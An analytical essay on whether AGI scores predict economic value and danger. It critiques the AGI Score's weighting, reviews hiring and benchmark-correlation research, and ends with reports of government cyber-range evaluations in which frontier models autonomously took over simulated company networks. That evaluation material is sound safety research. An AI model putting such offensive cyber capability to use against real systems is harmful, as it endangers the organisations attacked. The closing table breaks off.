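These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the definition's official website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures for its frontier model. The definition is a list of tasks rather than an automated test, so anyone can score a newer model by hand, but two scorers may disagree. Google DeepMind has since proposed its own taxonomy of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and scores based on it wouldn't continue this series.

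Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has made a forecast for the AGI Score, though. He gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast appears in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay he wrote with a writer at the magazine AI Frontiers (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). In a later note on the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident, but he gave no scores for them.

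### The cap and the equal weights

The score for each ability is capped, and GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics. As Khoja and Hiscott note, the best language models have performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this adds nothing to their totals. A successor to GPT-5 would gain nothing for proving important new theorems, but could gain up to 1% for rhythm by learning to clap along to a tune.

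A definition based on versatility needs the cap, because otherwise a pocket calculator's superhuman speed at arithmetic could make up for its inability to do anything else. But much of the economic value of software comes from what it does better than people. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got the maximum of 1% for reading speed, although GPT-5 reads much faster than any human. For a firm that needs a million contracts read, it matters a great deal whether a system matches a person's speed or exceeds it a thousandfold.

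Programming isn't among the ten abilities or their components. A model that becomes better at programming gains points only if the improvement also raises its scores on something that is tested, such as induction or working memory, so GPT-5 could have become twice as good at writing software and kept the same total.

Equal weighting also makes the total less informative about work. Speed counts as much as reasoning and consists of ten tests worth 1% each. The two that measure reaction time together count for twice as much as planning, which is worth 1%. Rhythm is also worth 1%, though few employers would value it as much as planning.

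The weights also affect how much progress a battery measures. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Those ten points reflected a more versatile model, which mattered to anyone who wanted it to read charts or answer the phone. But that third of the measured improvement was irrelevant to a company that used GPT-4 only to draft letters.

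Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and they accept that other schemes could be reasonable. Other researchers have started from the same theory but weighted its abilities very differently. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) keeps only five domains. Four cognitive domains share half the weight, and sensory and motor ability gets the other half. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same two categories. With these weights, a chatbot with full marks in all four cognitive domains and no body would score 50%, whereas its lack of motor skills wouldn't lower its AGI Score. The theory lists abilities but doesn't determine how much each should count, and neither set of weights is based on data about jobs or threats.

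### Memory and search outside the model

GPT-5 scored 0% for long-term memory storage even though its users can give it records of earlier conversations to read. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a programmer can load a whole codebase into a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) instead of relying on the model to remember the project. Similarly, a search tool lets a model look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability" and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

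A forecaster of economic effects, by contrast, needs to know how models perform with these tools, because companies deploy them together. Help-desk workers also look up customers' files instead of remembering every customer. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of highly specific facts that models take without using the internet. This is a fair measure of what the model can recall, but a law firm can learn little from it about how often the model would be wrong with access to a database of cases. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also differed only because of the software around the model.

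Hendrycks and colleagues also object to contortions on practical grounds, because long contexts are expensive, can overload a model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Where this is true, a zero for memory storage points to limits on the real work a system can do. A system can answer one-off tax questions without long-term memory, but it probably couldn't replace an office manager who has learned over the years which suppliers deliver late and which colleagues need reminding. The economic effect depends on whether the workaround does the job at an acceptable cost, and that can change as the tools improve even if the model's memory score stays at zero.

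Deciding consistently which workarounds shouldn't count is also hard. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which arguably uses skill at writing to make up for weakness at logic. GPT-5 took the battery in its "Auto" mode, which can include such reasoning, and received credit for the answers. If written reasoning is part of a system's intelligence, then a system that keeps written notes from one day to the next could also be said to have a memory.

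### Combining the ten scores

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores. With each ability marked out of 100%, GPT-5 scores 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, for a total of 57%. Ten extra points on any ability raise the total by the same amount, so a high score on one ability can fully make up for a low score on another.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest components, but under their scoring, a system that gets zero on one component loses only ten points from its total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general while failing completely at something essential, and proposes a stricter way to combine the same scores.

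His measure uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p:

AGI(p) = (the average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score for ability i. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages AGI(p) over p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-based measure. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%.

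GPT-5's geometric mean is 0, because the scores are multiplied together and its memory storage score is 0. Fourati's table lists 16% because he replaces zeros with a floor of 10^(-6), so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean 0. The 16% depends almost entirely on that floor. With a floor of 10^(-12), it would be about 4%.

The coherence-based measure is much less sensitive to this choice. The published GPT-5 scores, which total 57%, give about 23% with Fourati's floor and about 22% with a true zero. Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58%.

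Fourati also calculates what would happen if a successor to GPT-5 scored 30% for memory storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else. This change to the 57% row affects some means much more than others.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-5 | With 30% for memory storage | Can a strength make up for a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | Partly, unless any score is zero |
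| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% | Only a little |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% | No |
| Coherence-based measure | about 23% | about 54% | An average over several assumptions |

A modest improvement in one ability more than doubles the coherence-based measure. Such a measure would be hard to extrapolate from past scores, since most of the increase might come in a single step when developers solve one problem. That step would reflect a large economic change only if limited memory had been the main obstacle to AI doing most of the work.

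Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 scores of about 10% and 18%, depending on the model version. This is weak evidence because there is no reason percentages on two different tests should match, and ARC-AGI-2 is another measure of intelligence, not of outcomes in the world.

The arithmetic mean suits work that divides into separate tasks. Suppose a help desk gets ten equally common kinds of request, and staff take over any request the system can't handle. If the system fails completely at one kind, the firm loses a tenth of the possible savings.

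A stricter mean suits a job in which every step has to succeed. If a cyberattack has four independent steps and a system's chances of success at them are 90%, 90%, 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 70%, but the chance that the whole attack works is their product, about 7%. Raising one of the strong steps to 100% would increase that chance only to about 8%, while raising the weak step to 50% would increase it to about 36%. The geometric mean always ranks systems by their chance of completing the attack, because that chance is the geometric mean raised to the fourth power.

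Even then, the calculation should include only the abilities that the job requires. An attacker doesn't need a sense of rhythm, and may not need long-term memory if the attack is over within an hour. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's auditory score from about 60% to nearly zero. The score drops because GPT-5 got no points for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement, even though it got full marks for speech recognition. Fourati takes the drop as a sign that the original score was inflated, but a company that wants transcripts of its meetings would learn more from the original 60%, and more still from the speech recognition score alone.

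For some threats, the best summary of a system is its highest relevant score, not its average or its lowest. If a skilled biologist lacks only one piece of knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous, a system that can supply it is a danger however badly it does at everything else. AGI(p) can cover this case because it approaches the highest score as p becomes very large, but Fourati only uses values of p up to 1. His measure therefore corrects for hidden weaknesses but makes isolated strengths even harder to see than the arithmetic mean does.

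### General systems that would fail the battery

Suppose an AI system runs a large company well for ten years. It consists of several programs, one of which keeps a database of everything that has happened and passes the relevant parts to the others. None of the programs can store new experience internally. Almost anyone would call the whole system general, but if its database counts as a contortion, the system scores at most 90%, so it isn't AGI under the definition.

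A score of 100% may be enough to show that a system is general, because a system must be able to do so much to get it. But a general system might never score 100%, and the test could then wrongly classify it as not general.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's profile, meaning its ten separate scores, alongside the total. They were addressing the opposite problem, that a high total can hide a crippling weakness, but the advice partly answers this objection too. Anyone who read the company-running system's profile would see that it scored zero on memory storage and could ask whether the database made up for that. The system would still fall short of AGI under their definition, though, and its profile would still show a zero for something it does well in practice.

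For forecasting, the profile of scores is more useful than the total because readers can apply their own weights. A job tutoring schoolchildren by text might depend equally on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and GPT-5 averages 97% on those three. A job as a personal assistant working by phone might depend equally on hearing, working memory and long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 averages 33%. Its total score of 57% is a poor guide to either job. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition doesn't cover autonomous agency, so even the reweighted scores leave out something a good tutor needs, which is the ability to notice unprompted that a child is confused.

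### Human categories and machine parts

The ten abilities were derived from differences between people's test scores, and a machine's abilities need not divide up the same way. Factor analysis identifies which scores vary together among the people tested. An ability that hardly varies among them can't explain much of the difference in their scores, even if nobody could pass the test without it.

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an IQ test that involves working out which shape completes a pattern. Nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly, so differences between people's scores come mostly from reasoning. But Khoja and Hiscott report that top AI models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the same problems as text, which puts them above most humans. They also cite an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing the logic and found that models did much worse. A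 test that measures reasoning in people may therefore largely measure how well a model perceives the puzzle.

One weakness in a machine can then lower its score in several categories of human ability. GPT-5 lost points for visual perception, visual reasoning and scanning. It also lost points for visual working memory and for induction, where Khoja and Hiscott think perception was the main obstacle. These losses account for ten of its 43 missing points. If they share a cause, a single advance in vision could recover most of them, and the AGI Score would jump even though the model's reasoning had barely changed.

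Speed is another category that may mean something different in machines. Psychologists include reaction time in their tests because it correlates with other mental abilities in people. A developer can make a model respond faster by running it on better chips, without improving its reasoning.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, takes this argument furthest. People can hold only about seven items in working memory and forget what they learn over time, whereas a language model processes its whole context in parallel. Reddy concludes that the human categories reflect human limits and that using them to compare models with people is meaningless. His experiment adds little support. Every model he tested scored 100% on knowledge when he required an exact match with the expected answer, but only 25% to 62% when another model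 judged whether the idea was right. A more lenient marker should not give lower marks, so a scoring error is the most likely explanation.

The conclusion is also too strong. Employers designed most jobs around human abilities, and they expect whoever does the work to remember what happened the day before. A checklist of human abilities is a sensible way to find where a machine would fail as a direct replacement for a person. It is less informative once firms reorganise the work around what the machine does well, for example by having it record everything needed for the next day's work.

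## Whether general scores predict economic performance

A test can weight tasks oddly and still be useful to forecasters if its scores correlate with performance at paid work. Few employers need anyone to complete patterns of shapes, as some IQ tests require, but people who are good at it tend to do better at their jobs. AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate with each other, typically more strongly than people's scores on different mental tests. If those scores also correlate with performance at paid work, a forecaster could use an intelligence score as a stand-in for economic ability.

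### General ability and job performance in people

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a summary of 85 years of research on hiring, gives the best-known estimate for people. It reports a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Test scores therefore account for about 26% of the variance in performance (0.51 squared).

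*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the estimate to 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the differences. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists a later update of 0.23, or about 5%.

The dispute is mainly about a statistical correction. Suppose a firm hires only applicants with high test scores. Its employees then have similar scores, so the correlation between scores and performance is weak among them, even if it would have been strong among all applicants. Researchers correct for this by scaling the correlation up. They have usually taken the size of the correction from studies that test applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80% of studies test people who already have the job, and most of those people got it for reasons other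 than the test. Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring has barely narrowed the range of scores in these studies, so the usual correction is far too large.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reject the revision in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Most of the data on ability comes from a test battery used by the US government's employment service, and the battery's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. They say that these figures show a narrowed range among existing employees, and that Sackett and colleagues assumed otherwise without analysing them. They also point out that 0.51 was an estimate for jobs of medium complexity, whereas the revised figure covers a wider mix of jobs. The two sides still disagree about the size of the correlation but agree that it is positive.

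The correlation also varies between jobs and workplaces. Sackett and colleagues report an average of 0.31, and the spread around it implies a correlation below 0.13 in about one setting in ten. In their revised figures, tests of general ability no longer stand out from other ways of choosing employees.

| Way of choosing employees | Correlation with job performance, Schmidt and Hunter | Correlation with job performance, Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
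|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific measures tend to predict job performance better than measures of general traits. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that general ability is a main cause of job knowledge and of good work samples. Both could be right, because a bookkeeping test can predict how well someone keeps books better than an IQ test does, even if clever people learn bookkeeping faster. This is a reason to expect tests of realistic work to predict an AI's economic performance better than tests of general ability do.

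### Why the human result may not carry over

Job applicants share many abilities that no hiring test measures. Nearly all of them can remember yesterday's instructions, tell when a customer is getting angry and work on the same project for a month. Because nearly everyone has these abilities, they explain little of the difference in job performance, just as eyesight explains little of the difference in scores on Raven's matrices. A correlation of 0.31 or 0.51 therefore holds among people who already have everything else the job requires. A model could score higher than every applicant and still be unable to do the job because it lacks one of the abilities they share.

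Test scores that correlate with job performance can predict who is likely to do better, but not whether anyone will do well enough. An employer who uses an IQ test to rank ten applicants for a bookkeeping job can assume that even the lowest scorer won't invent an invoice and insist that it is real, but can't assume this of an AI model.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) describes further differences between models and the people psychologists test. Psychologists can treat people as separate draws from a population, but developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. They also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for benchmarks they already know. These practices can make benchmark scores rise together without any underlying ability that would extend to untested work.

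These are reasons not to assume that the human correlation holds for AI models, but models may have a similar one. To find out, researchers have to compare models' scores on general tests with their performance at work or, since few researchers have that data, with their scores on tests that resemble work.

### What AI benchmarks have in common

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, calculated the rank correlation between models' scores on each pair of 15 benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that ranks high in mathematics therefore usually ranks high in coding. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the correlations for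 those pairs are imprecise.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch looked for the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first, which Epoch calls general capability, gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures about half of the variation. The second captures much less and is barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and completing office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it Claudiness because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

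A large general component has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability affects performance on many apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Both cases produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

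The two explanations imply different forecasts for work that no benchmark covers. Suppose general scores double and no developer has collected any data on, say, settling marine insurance claims. In the deep case, models should have become much better at settling those claims anyway. In the contingent case, they would improve only once someone decided the training data was worth paying for. General scores could then predict economic performance well in programming, where developers have invested heavily, but poorly in the rest of the economy.

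### Two skills that improve together

Two skills can also correlate simply because newer models are better at both. In this invented example, three companies each release a model in 2024 and another in 2026.

| Model | Year | Puzzle score | Bookkeeping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 35 |
| D | 2026 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 75 |

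The correlation between puzzle and bookkeeping scores is 0.87 across all six models, but exactly zero within either year. Puzzle scores would not help a firm choose a bookkeeping system in 2026, because F is much better than D at puzzles but the two are equally good at bookkeeping.

If puzzle-solving and bookkeeping skills keep rising together, a forecaster could take a puzzle score of 80 as a sign that models have reached the 2026 standard of bookkeeping. The forecaster could infer the same from the date, though, and the score would stop being a reliable sign as soon as someone trained a model specifically for puzzles, as the builders of the small ARC solvers did.

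Scores on real benchmarks are more closely related than this. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, and analysed the 19 models that had scores on all five of his core tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human test batteries. After he removed the linear trend with release date from each score, the figure was still 77%. Models that score well for their release date on one of these tests therefore tend to do so on the others.

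The percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable because they depend on which tests each study includes. Five academic tests have more in common with each other than the tests in Epoch's collection, which include playing games and operating a desktop computer.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models. By the later period, models were also scoring near the maximum on some tests, and when most models score above 90%, chance affects their ranking more. The evidence is too weak to establish a decline, but if there is one, general scores will predict performance at any particular kind of work less well.

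### Zhu's two tests of economic benchmarks

None of Krakauer's core tests was meant to represent paid work outside programming. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asks whether economic benchmarks measure something that general scores miss. Zhu uses a 6 July 2026 copy of the public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all the models the same way. Zhu kept 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The main analysis uses the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

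Four of the twelve are economic:

- GDPval has judges compare models' work on professional tasks.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks that an agent completes through a computer's command line.
- τ³-Banking has an agent carry out multi-step banking procedures according to a bank's policies.
- τ²-Bench tests whether an agent can use software tools while it talks to a simulated customer.

The other eight cover academic knowledge, physics, scientific and terminal coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data, but the only evidence for this is the study's own file timestamps, which are weaker evidence than a public registration.

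Zhu first tested the structure of the scores by extracting three factors. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on this factor, and after Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15 points Zhu had set as the threshold for a large effect, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true drop could be zero or more than 30 points.

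The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu used a standard rule that keeps a factor only if it captures more variance than random data of the same size would produce, and only one factor met it. When three factors were extracted anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But so did a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, and its loading was higher than those of two of the economic benchmarks. This factor also correlated strongly with one of the other two factors, so it is hardly a separate economic ability.

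In the second test, Zhu predicted models' scores on one economic benchmark at a time from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks, always for models that the prediction method had not been fitted to. The simplest general index was the average of the eleven scores.

| Information used | Differences in the hidden economic score explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| First factor only | 11% |
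| Average of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and details of the model | 80% |

Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than the average did. The improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, and it was about the same size when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. It was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

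Whether the three factors predict better than the average depends on the prediction method. The figures for both come from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs. Another linear method gave nearly the same improvement over the average. But the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted more accurately, and because trees can easily go wrong with several inputs and only 96 cases. That is reasonable, but Zhu hadn't specified a method in the plan, so the advantage of using several factors is less certain than the finding that the average alone predicts well.

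### How both of Zhu's findings can be true

Several factors predict the economic benchmarks better than one index does, even though those benchmarks have no factor of their own. The factors capture information about models that the index leaves out, but that information isn't specifically economic. Zhu's three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones.

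The two tests also set different standards. To count as a second factor with 96 models, a pattern had to capture as much variance as about 1.6 benchmarks, and the strongest candidate captured 0.9. A pattern that captures much less variance can still reliably improve a prediction. The threshold for a second factor would be lower with more models, so a larger study might find one.

For a forecaster, the 77% matters more than the difference between 77% and 81%. Release timing and model scale together left 54% unexplained, while the average left 23%. By this rough calculation, the average accounted for more than half of what timing and scale had missed. Unlike the puzzle scores in the invented table, general scores therefore provide information about performance on work-like tests beyond the fact that newer models are better.

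But the 77% probably overstates how well an intelligence measure could predict economic performance. Zhu predicted GDPval from the other eleven benchmarks, three of which were also economic. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. An index made only of puzzles and exam questions might do much worse. The average also differs from the general factor, which explained only 11% by itself, so a forecaster can't assume that a statistically dominant factor will predict well.

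The predictions can also be far off for individual models. Even with three factors, the method underestimated the GDPval score of one version of Grok 4.3 by more than a standard deviation, and it overestimated the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A firm buying one model can't average out such errors the way a forecaster following the whole industry can.

### Tests built from occupations

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) compare general benchmarks with job-specific tests. They used the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and tasks to generate requests that a worker might send to a chatbot, such as asking for help planning a piece of software. They then built a 50-question benchmark for each of 43 occupations that GDPval also covers, tested ten models on these benchmarks and had another language model judge the answers.

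Models' rankings on each occupation's benchmark correlated with their rankings on GDPval's tasks for the same occupation, at 0.67 on average. In most comparisons, these new benchmarks predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did, though not every difference was statistically significant. This resembles the revised findings on hiring, in which job-specific measures predicted performance somewhat better than general ability did.

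The evidence is weak because it covers only ten models. With so few, a rank correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to about 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations helps less than it seems to, since the same ten models appear in all of them.

Wan and colleagues also found that models ranked similarly across different kinds of work. They built another 143 benchmarks from real users' requests, each covering one type of work activity. One model was clearly ahead on 37 of these, and in 35 cases it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This might reflect general ability across work tasks, or the judge, which was also a language model, might have given that model's style higher scores whatever the subject.

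General benchmarks may predict performance in the tested occupations well because so many of the benchmarks cover similar work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to the tasks people do in their jobs. Wan and colleagues cite the paper's finding that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

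If an index weighted subjects by that effort, a 10-point gain in mathematics and coding alone would raise it by about 4 points, even with no change in the occupations where more than 96% of people work. A correlation between coding tests and other computer-based tests can't show whether the index would predict performance in nursing, sales or building maintenance. Even GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations, all of which consist mostly of knowledge work.

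### Matching abilities to the demands of a task

The strongest evidence for ability measures comes from ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a three-step method that uses a profile of abilities instead of a single total. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

1. A language model grades each test question on 18 scales, according to how much the question demands of, for example, reasoning, attention or knowledge of a subject.
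2. The researchers look at how a model's success falls as the demand on each scale rises. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.
3. A statistical model learns from past results how the demands of a question affect each AI system's chance of success. It can then predict that chance for new questions, once someone has graded them.

Suppose one model has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in legal knowledge, and a second has 3 in reasoning and 4 in legal knowledge. The first will probably fail a contract question that demands 3 in reasoning and 4 in legal knowledge, while the second has a better chance. A logic puzzle that demands 4 in reasoning and no legal knowledge would favour the first model. A single total could not predict both results, because it would rank the models in the same order for every task.

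Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Their predictions were better than those of methods that worked directly from the question text, especially for tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen before. An intelligence-based definition needs this kind of evidence that measured abilities can help predict performance beyond the tests used to measure them. The method also avoids the AGI Score's arbitrary weights, because each task's demands determine which abilities count.

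To forecast economic effects this way, someone would have to grade the demands of actual jobs. This seems feasible for jobs made up of separate questions, such as answering customers' emails about refunds. It would be harder for a job like managing a building site, where a decision can cause problems months later. If a job requires something that none of the 18 scales covers, a model could meet every graded demand and still fail, just as it could fail because it lacks an ability that all human applicants share.

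### From test scores to the economy

All these studies of models use one set of test scores to predict another. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, are closer to paid work than puzzles are, but they are still tests. Zhu notes that leaderboard data does not settle whether the scores predict performance on professional tasks outside the leaderboard, and Wan and colleagues leave the link to wages, employment and productivity for future research.

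Each further step can weaken the relation. An index that explains 77% of the differences in scores on a work-like test has a correlation of about 0.88 with those scores. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with a model's value to an employer, roughly the higher of the estimates for people. If the index is related to that value only through what the test measures, its correlation with value is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, and it explains about 19% of the differences in value.

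Employers also have to start using the model. Wan and colleagues used a language model to simulate workers with access to a chatbot, and estimated that the chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on each of 7,159 tasks in their list. Anthropic's data showed little or no use of Claude for 79% of those tasks. The estimated savings may be too high because the workers were simulated, and people may use other chatbots for some of the tasks. But Wan and colleagues also found obstacles in the simulations that a better test score wouldn't remove, such as rules about private data and company software that the chatbot couldn't reach.

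Growth and employment are even harder to link to scores. Zhu could compare 96 model configurations because each had its own score on every benchmark, but an economy's growth and employment can't be broken down by model. The US unemployment rate in any month reflects every model in use, along with interest rates, trade and many other factors. Researchers can compare firms or occupations that use AI to different degrees, but this measures the effects of using AI, not how those effects depend on a model's intelligence score. For the economy as a whole, forecasters have only one history, in which AI scores have risen steadily, so the scores will correlate with anything else that rose over the same years.

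## General scores and dangerous capability

An index built from many benchmarks may track economic output reasonably well, because economic output also combines many kinds of work. But a disaster can depend on a single skill: someone planning a cyberattack needs a model that can break into networks, and its scores in history or music make no difference. A model's danger depends on how well it performs in a few skills, who can use it, and which safeguards limit what it will do for them. General scores average over many skills and don't measure access or safeguards.

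In the AGI Score, for example, general knowledge makes up 10% of the total, and virology is a small part of one subject within it. If a model went from knowing less virology than a biology student to knowing more than most virologists, its total might rise by only a fraction of a point. Hacking, like programming, isn't one of the ten abilities in the score.

Harm can also require less reliability than paid work does, so a system that would fail any sensible pass mark for a job could still be useful to an attacker. No insurer would use a system that handled only 30% of claims correctly. But if each attempt at an attack has an independent 30% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. With ten attempts, it is about 97%.

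### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and has models try to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

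AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results from spring 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the best frontier score on ARC-AGI-3 at 0.50%, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the range. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

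AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

Mythos Preview does not appear to have a published ARC-AGI-3 score, so we can't tell whether it failed that test while passing AISI's. Scores for Anthropic's later Fable models don't settle the question. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, an article on the technology news site *The Decoder*, cites ARC Prize for a score of around 20% for "Fable-class" models, but ARC Prize's *Results* page lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that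 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention terms would have exposed the private test set, which may be one reason for the missing scores.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, allows a comparison between ARC-AGI-3 and The Last Ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone relying on that score would have concluded that the model could do almost nothing in an unfamiliar environment, but it took over a simulated company network by itself in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones.

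Whether this makes GPT-5.5 a false negative depends on how much harm counts as severe. The range had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had gained access to the network, but that the tests couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. GPT-5.5 is a clear false negative if the outcome is the ability to take over a poorly protected business, but not if it is the ability to bring down a national power grid, because these ranges provide no evidence that GPT-5.5 could do that.

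### Astra and the Critical level

In autumn 2026 the two kinds of score rose together. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Two days later ARC Prize published Astra's leading scores on ARC-AGI-3.

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

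AISI has since tested these models on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

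| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Zero Energy (hardened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Never finished; averaged 16 of 32 steps | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Finished 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No known score | Finished 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | Never finished |
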